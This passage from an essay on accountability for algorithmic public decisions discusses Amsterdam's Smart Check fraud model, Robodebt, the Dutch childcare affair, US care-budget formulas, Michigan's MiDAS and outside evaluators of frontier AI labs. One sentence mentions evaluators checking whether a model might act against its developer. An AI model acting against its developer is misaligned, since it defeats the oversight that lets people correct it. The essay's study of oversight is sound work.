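A better test would be to look at an organisation that took the principles seriously, had no product to sell and let outsiders see the results. Amsterdam came close to meeting these conditions with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated together.

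Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. From 2019, the city worked on a model to replace the caseworkers' first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

The team chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The team also tried to avoid stand-ins for these, such as postcodes. The city assessed privacy and human rights, trained staff not to trust the model too much and consulted outside experts. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's personal data commission approved the project.

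The team dropped some variables in response to comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop, but the city went ahead. The council had argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate.

It had to decide what a fair model would be. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

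| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last one. The invented fraud model showed the same conflict. The city chose the second measure, which spreads the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across groups. It rejected the last as too focused on the model's efficiency.

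The team then ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had staff investigate the flagged ones again, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do, and found that these instead affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

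To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among those who had not, it did the reverse. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked for this, and Lighthouse Reports found it later.

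In 2023, the city used the model for about three months on nearly 1,600 live applications. An employee checked each flag before a full investigation began. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

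Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because its cut-off score was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the past cases used in training had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have helped. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and may be partly due to chance, since the 1,600 applications produced fairly few wrongful flags in each group. The journalists could not settle the matter because privacy law kept them from seeing individual records, and the city, which ran their tests for them, could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

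The project team wanted another year, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### One pilot, two verdicts

Supporters of principles can fairly claim Smart Check as a success. Amsterdam set out to make the model fair, tested whether it was, and dropped it when it couldn't show that it was. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French benefits agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's principles, by contrast, seem to have changed what its developers did at almost every stage, and the testing they prompted produced the evidence against the model.

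Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, draws the opposite lesson. He says Amsterdam used every tool that responsible AI recommends and still carried on with a fundamentally bad idea. In his view, the tests encouraged officials to ask how to make the model fair when they should have asked whether to score welfare applicants at all. The people most affected had opposed the scoring in March 2022, more than a year before the city used the model on live applications, but they had no power to make the city listen.

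Both accounts are partly right, but neither gives enough weight to who made the final decision. The developers had found the bias and still wanted to continue. A politician who had to explain himself to an elected council stopped them. He later told the council that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" an algorithm with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The principles led to the tests, but the results had consequences because he had to answer to the council. This fits the meta-analysis on codes of conduct quite well, and it means that Smart Check offers little support for relying on developers alone, even conscientious ones in a public body.

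The council was a fairly weak forum. Its members learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to launch, after years of work. Stopping the model also returned applicants to caseworkers whose errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls the decision "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

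The public record is also out of date. The city's entry in a national register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists two advantages the developers had hoped for: that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process, and that it judges applications better than staff. The pilot contradicted the claim about accuracy and cast serious doubt on the one about equality.

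### Questioning a frontier laboratory

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish principles too, and in the autumn of 2026 two of them let outsiders check their work. Bovens's definition suggests asking, for each arrangement, who can question the company, who can publish the answers, and who can impose consequences.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to the company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance because more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. This change may well produce better behaviour, but it also makes parts of the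 document harder to use against the company, because it is easier to show that a model broke a specific rule than that it lacked care. Anyone can compare the models' behaviour with the text and complain, but the Model Spec itself gives nobody outside OpenAI the power to demand an explanation, and OpenAI can rewrite it.

Outside assessors come closer to a forum. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Evaluators would instead see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that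 six METR employees had received company equipment and desks.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

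Publishing the evidence was harder. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, had reported that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, and it did not. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check whether they would have interpreted it differently.

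The terms of outside evaluations vary between companies and have changed quickly. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published post. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as assessors who would publish independently, though OpenAI can still redact confidential information and ask for delays. But in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators reported that the companies had withheld nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

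| Arrangement | Who can question? | Who can publish? | Who can impose consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | City council; journalists with public records | Council and journalists | The responsible official, who answers to the council |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Anyone, but OpenAI need not answer | Anyone, without inside evidence | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with access that Anthropic grants | METR, subject to redactions | Anthropic; METR can only criticise |
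| Assessors at OpenAI | Four organisations, within an agreed scope | The assessors, subject to redactions and possible delays | OpenAI; the assessors can only criticise |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rightly rejects this comparison. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can punish the bank, whereas METR can't fine Anthropic or block a release.

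Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November assessment but did not otherwise pay it. The social ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show that METR softened its findings. METR also opened its report with the redactions, which an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do.

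Criticism can still have some effect. After METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February, it said it expected the company to revise the public version in the ways its updated review anticipated. METR's role resembles that of the ombudsmen in Bovens's account, except that METR gets its right to ask questions from the company it is questioning, whereas an ombudsman usually gets it from a statute. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could say so publicly, and the prospect of embarrassment might deter Anthropic from ending it, but this has not been tested.

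Assessors of this kind also examine a limited set of dangers, such as whether a model might act against its developer or speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. They don't take complaints from people a system has judged. If a benefits agency used one of these companies' models to write its fraud letters, a claimant wrongly accused of fraud could not ask METR to review her letter.

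## Do notices, appeals and human review correct wrong decisions?

Notice and appeal, the core of the due process remedy, correct a wrong decision only if the claimant understands the notice, appeals and wins.

### From 1,000 mistakes to 96 corrections

As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions. Of the people affected, 80% understand the notice, 20% of those appeal, and 60% of those who appeal win:

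1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 96 errors corrected.

The other 904 mistakes stand. Changing one rate at a time gives these results:

| Change to the procedure | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Everyone understands the notice | 120 |
| Every appeal succeeds | 160 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 192 |
| Everyone who understands the notice appeals | 480 |

Doubling the appeal rate would correct more wrong decisions than having a tribunal that decided every appeal correctly. Even if everyone who understood the notice appealed, more than half of the wrong decisions would go uncorrected.

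Agencies rarely know how many of their decisions are wrong, so published figures usually start from all refusals rather than from wrong ones. KFF, an American health-policy research group, reports such figures for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run public health cover, mostly for older people. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of insurers' refusals to approve care in advance, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals appealed. That is about 96 reversals for every 1,000 refusals. Many of the unchallenged refusals were probably correct, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Even so, appeals succeeded so often that it would be surprising if most of the strong cases had reached a reviewer.

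The multiplication leaves out that a single successful appeal might lead the agency to correct its rule, which would help thousands of people who never complained. Citron's argument for paying experts to examine software depends on this wider effect, and Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an agency can prevent it.

### A year's wages divided by 26

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department took a person's yearly pay from tax records, divided it by the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, officials inferred that the person had under-reported their income. They could send evidence to rebut this,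 and if they did not, the department demanded the money.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. He then loses his job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100. The department averages his A$26,000 pay over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight and would reduce each benefit payment by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, it calculates a debt of A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

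The claimant with the $400 problem was affected by the same error, except that the averaging covered thirteen weeks instead of 26 fortnights. Averaging is reliable only when someone's pay is steady, and many people on benefits work irregular hours. In a report for the later Royal Commission, summarised by Austaxpolicy, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford added that students are especially exposed to this error because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

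The department that ran Robodebt had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. An internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the figure that staff reached by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage includes small differences, so it does not measure how much money was at stake. Still, the analysis was the kind of test that supporters of system-level evaluation ask for, and the department went ahead despite the result.

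The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Some of the supposed debts dated back to 2010–11, so people had to look for old payslips and bank statements, although the department had legal powers to obtain pay records itself. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that disadvantage, disability or distress kept some people from replying at all. About 60% of the 2,600 people in a 2015 pilot did not respond. If only 40% of people got past the first step of the illustration and the other rates stayed the same, appeals would correct 48 errors in 1,000.

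The department sent some debts to private collectors, who earned a commission on what they recovered. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that more than A$750 million was wrongly recovered from 381,000 people. Several people died by suicide while the department was pursuing them, and the mothers of two young men who died by suicide gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

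### Rulings that changed nothing

On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records, which it could demand from employers. Carney made five rulings against such debts that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the department appealed none of them. It continued to average other people's incomes.

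In each of these cases the claimant appealed and won, which is how due process is supposed to work. But the rulings had no wider effect, because the tribunal heard first appeals in private and did not publish the decisions. A case became public only if someone appealed it to the tribunal's second tier, and since the claimant had won, only the government had a reason to do so. By accepting each defeat, officials kept other claimants, and even other tribunal members, from learning about the rulings.

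The department argued that tribunal members disagreed about averaging, so it could reject the reasoning of those who had ruled against it. That disagreement was a good reason to ask a court for a binding answer, but the department's own lawyers had found no error in Carney's decision that would justify an appeal. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that she had not read Carney's decision. The New Daily reports her as saying that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. But she had received a list of the important ones.

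The tribunal was also too small to correct the scheme case by case. Even if it had decided only Robodebt appeals and every claimant had won, 13,000 decisions a year would have helped 52,000 people in four years, or less than 14% of the 381,000.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in early 2017, but it also failed as a check on the scheme. Officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had held legal advice since 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with that law. They first withheld the advice from the Ombudsman, then sent it with the false explanation that the scheme had since changed to deal with the problem. In April, the Ombudsman reported that the scheme met legal requirements, and ministers and officials cited his report for two years to defend it.

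The government addressed whether averaging was lawful only after two women with lawyers sued in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. Deanna Amato sued in June, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. The lawsuits led officials to ask for the opinion of the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who told them in September that the method was unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and the court declared, with the government's consent, that Amato's debt was invalid. The scheme closed completely in June 2020.

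### Findings, refunds and reforms

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted that day in his statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Officials had expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion. It saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and unwind, a net loss of about A$565 million. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Commission concluded that people's right to have their own cases reviewed "could make no impression" on a failure of this scale.

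The government cancelled the debts it had based on averaging and repaid what it had collected, whether or not people had complained. The tribunal could have helped only a small share of the people repaid, so most of them had never won an appeal there. Compensation for the harm took longer. Lawyers reopened an earlier A$112 million settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

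The payments were still due months later. In August, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the company that financed the lawsuit was appealing over its payout. In September, parliament passed a law to protect the compensation (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The money is tax-free and will not reduce anyone's benefits, and recipients should have it before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

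Individual officials have faced few consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions they made to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

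Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would help one person's appeal lead to corrections of other people's debts. The benefits agency should track tribunal rulings that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and the tribunal should publish them. The commission also recommended that agencies that automate decisions explain in plain language how the process works, offer a clear way to seek review, and open their rules to independent experts. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

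Some of these changes have happened. A 2024 law replaced the tribunal, and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that the Royal Commission wanted to revive, has published a *Social Security Issues Paper*. But more than three years after the Royal Commission's report, Australia still does not have the general legal framework for automated decisions that the Commission recommended. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead the work on it. In September, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

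### Dutch judges and the all-or-nothing rule

In Australia, the government ignored correct rulings. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the highest court for such cases upheld a harsh rule for years.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and required them to pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent could not document her whole contribution or had made a small mistake in the paperwork, officials often reclaimed the entire year's allowance, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Some lower-court judges ruled for parents who appealed, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that the law did not allow a smaller repayment. It reversed this position in October 2019 and acknowledged in 2021 that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

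A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised the courts as well as ministers and officials. Judges had reviewed one family's file at a time, sometimes with documents missing, to decide whether that family met the conditions. A better notice would not have helped a parent whose judge agreed with the tax authority's reading of the law. The court that struck down SyRI in 2020 instead examined the design of the whole system.

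Human review failed here too. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the authority chose which applications to check using a model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. An official then examined each high-scoring application with no information about why it had scored high. The state now offers at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim.

### Two formulas that lost in court

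Courts have done much better in some American disputes over home care for disabled people. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues) describes how lawsuits in Idaho and Arkansas exposed errors that no claimant could have found alone.

In 2011, Idaho introduced a formula to set care budgets under Medicaid for people with developmental disabilities. Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy and works for an engineering firm, saw his budget fall from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. The state kept the formula, a spreadsheet, secret. A lawsuit that grew to cover more than 4,000 people brought out what was wrong with it:

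- The state had 3,512 records of participants' care, but built the formula from the 733 it considered complete and reliable.
- Assessors copied information by hand from about 17 pages onto worksheets, which made mistakes likely.
- Officials knew that the formula needed recalculating every year as costs changed, and did not do it.
- Nobody checked whether the budgets met people's needs.

An early injunction, upheld by a federal appeals court in 2015, stopped the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice. In 2016, the trial judge held that the formula was so unreliable that its results were arbitrary and violated due process. The state had to tell people the reasons for any reduction, including the scores behind it, but the judge did not require the notices to mention the formula. The state also had to submit a plan to give each person a suitable representative before an appeal, because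 the judge thought few participants could manage one alone with no explanation or written standards to argue from.

In Arkansas, nurses had used their own judgement to decide how many hours of care a person needed. The state replaced this with software that grouped people by their answers in an assessment and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, although his condition had not changed.

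The litigation revealed that the software did not follow its own design. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that a vendor had installed a version that failed to account for diabetes, and that an error in coding cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. A hearing officer who compared Ledgerwood's hours with the computer's output would have found no discrepancy.

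A federal judge in Arkansas ruled in 2016 that notices must identify the particular factors behind a cut in care, though the state need not explain the whole algorithm. In Ledgerwood's separate state case, judges blocked the software because officials had not told the public, when they proposed the new rule, that it would replace nurses' discretion. As a result, thousands of people kept their care. Four days after losing, the state issued an emergency rule to keep using the software. A court blocked that too, and five months later the state brought back an amended version through the proper procedure.

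These cases support the due process camp more than Robodebt does, because constitutional and procedural rights gave the claimants a way to attack the formula. In these lawsuits, unlike in an individual appeal, the lawyers could obtain the formula and pay experts to examine it, and the judges could make orders that protected everyone. But Brown and colleagues find that relief in such lawsuits is almost always delayed and can be temporary. Seiler and Ledgerwood also had support from legal organisations, while someone with $400 at stake may not find a lawyer.

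### A person in the loop

Many laws rely on an official to catch a computer's mistakes before they do harm. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require officials to have discretion to override it, and others require a person's involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence in the research that people can do what these policies expect, since they often cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. He argues that the policies may even do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who approves its output, and can blame the same official when the tool goes wrong.

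Poland formerly used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. That doesn't prove that the software was often wrong, but a right to override has little value if staff lack the time to use it or fear having to justify themselves to a supervisor.

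Recent experiments with language models have found similar deference even among people trained in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw accurate suggestions from ChatGPT. The others saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and were free to ignore them. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. The trial was small, and a good current model would make errors in far fewer than half of the cases. Fewer errors should reduce the harm, but a reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct outputs may also check the next one less carefully.

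The effort it takes to disagree with an AI also affects whether reviewers catch its errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check labels that an AI had suggested. Participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A benefits office could discourage staff from rejecting wrong fraud flags by letting them approve a flag with one click but requiring a written report to reject it.

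Reviewers may also fail to notice that a system is biased. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in 2025 with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. Some participants overruled the advice partly because of their own prejudices, so adding a human reviewer could introduce a new bias.

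People do not always defer to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that people did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. That pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful.

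The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and nobody told the staff. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike the Dutch officials, they had other information about the case, including what the caller had said.

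### What better review has achieved

Supporters of due process can answer that most of these failures came from not providing it. Robodebt's letters did not give people the evidence against them, and under *Goldberg*, an agency could not cut off welfare first and leave the recipient to disprove an inference. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people need a credible second look from an impartial reviewer, with remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule. Carney's rulings corrected only outcomes, because the department could ignore their reasoning.

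This is a good answer for Robodebt, where a better design already existed. Before the scheme, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, officials used averaging fairly rarely, usually with the person's agreement and alongside other evidence that their income had been regular. If the department had obtained the pay records before it claimed a debt, the man in the example would never have received a letter, so he would not have had to understand a notice or win an appeal. Moving the burden of proof back to the agency therefore does more than improving any one step in the appeals illustration, though it makes each investigation slower and more expensive.

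The answer is weaker for the Dutch case, in which parents went before judges and still lost. Better procedure could have given the court complete files, but it would not have guaranteed a more humane interpretation of the law.

Courts have made some practical improvements. West Virginia kept the factors in its own care-budget formula secret until a federal judge intervened. In 2018, the court approved a notice that briefly explained how the state had calculated the budget and why it had changed, and people gained a way to report errors before having to appeal. These changes and Idaho's representatives address the steps at which most people drop out. Figures on how many more mistakes these measures corrected are hard to find, so the case for them still rests mainly on common sense.

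There is some experimental evidence on human reviewers. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that busy staff would look for ways around them.

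Green would require agencies to produce this kind of evidence themselves. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would review its case before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The agency could test its reviewers by slipping 50 files with known mistakes into their ordinary work, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers caught only 20, they would have missed more mistakes than they caught, and the agency should not rely on their review to justify stopping someone's payments before a hearing.

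## Can due process duties reach the company that built the system?

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of fraud, often without an official reading the file. Private contractors had helped plan, build and manage MiDAS. People who said it had wrongly accused them sued the agency, its officials and the contractors. Few other American lawsuits have tested so directly whether a government's constitutional duties extend to the companies that supply its systems.

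The agency had financial reasons to look for fraud. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### How silence became a finding of fraud

MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", Judge David Lawson wrote in December 2020 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. It ran on logic trees, which are branching rules that lead from each answer to another question or to a result:

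1. The software compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had declared. If they differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
2. She had 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. If she missed the deadline, the logic tree led to a finding that she had knowingly misled the agency.
3. Some answers led to the same finding, even if she also said she had not meant to give false information. The software had no way to work out what anyone had intended.
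4. It then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

Many of these people had no reason to expect a letter. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Ten months later, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She did not reply, and in May 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Michelle Davison had moved house, and a notice sent to her old address came back as undeliverable. She gave the agency her new address, but it never sent the questionnaire again. She says she learned of the accusation when the federal government withheld her tax refund. She eventually won a late appeal.

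Ignoring an email in 2014 is very weak evidence that someone lied on a form in 2013, even though claimants had agreed to keep their addresses up to date and check their accounts, and Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails.

The agency also created false discrepancies through "income spreading", the same averaging that caused the $400 problem and Robodebt's debts. It found that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of thirteen weeks in 2014, and that it had overpaid her by $362 each week. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, which complicates the example, though people with large debts may settle for reasons other than guilt.

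Averaging wages over a quarter affected many others. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports on a review of fraud findings in which staff had played some part. The agency had by then reversed 6,872 of these findings, and 72% of the reversals involved wage averaging, which the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed findings based on averaging unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so some of the people it cleared may have had undeclared earnings.

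Staff involvement offered limited protection because officials applied the same logic trees as the automated system. The contractors argued that human examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. Lawson replied that the trees required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to answer, whoever applied them. Human involvement was also doubtful in places. One plaintiff's case moved through its final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

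### What the 93% figure measures

State staff re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made automatically and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93%. That figure is the best-known fact about MiDAS. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it in December, and Associated Press (2017) traced it to Sander Levin, the congressman who had requested the inquiry. The review covered less than half of the more than 53,000 cases MiDAS had flagged, but Carr gives 93% as the error rate of the whole system.

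The state finished a fuller review in August 2017. It covered people who had not appealed, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings with and without an investigator:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
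| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The overall figure of about 44,000 reversals comes from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Some people still owed money after a reversal. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake would have to return $1,000, but a fraud finding could raise the bill to $5,000.

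The same review provides some of the best evidence of how little appeals can achieve. Only 4,955 fraud cases from the period had gone through appeal. The state found about nine times as many wrong fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

### A consultant and a software company

The division of work in Michigan resembled the invented case. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting company, advised the agency and then managed the project. FAST Enterprises adapted its commercial software to the agency's needs, and the agency wrote the logic trees.

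CSG had recommended spreading earnings over time when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought such findings were too harsh on claimants. CSG helped write the request for proposals, which called for a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention".

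The agency ignored other advice from CSG that would have helped claimants. CSG wanted the questionnaire to say clearly that it concerned fraud and to state how much money was at stake. It also suggested that an examiner review the system's recommendations, although a weakness of this proposal was that an examiner who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval.

FAST's contract, signed in August 2011, made it responsible for configuring almost all of MiDAS, training staff, and developing templates for the questionnaires and notices. Witnesses disagreed about whether its employees also helped write the wording. FAST's strongest defence was that it had built what its customer ordered.

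### When a contractor acts for the state

Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while using state authority. They cannot use it to claim damages from a state agency, but they can sue individual officials. Qualified immunity protects an official unless earlier cases had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful. Private contractors do not have that immunity, though they can sometimes argue that they relied in good faith on the law as it then stood.

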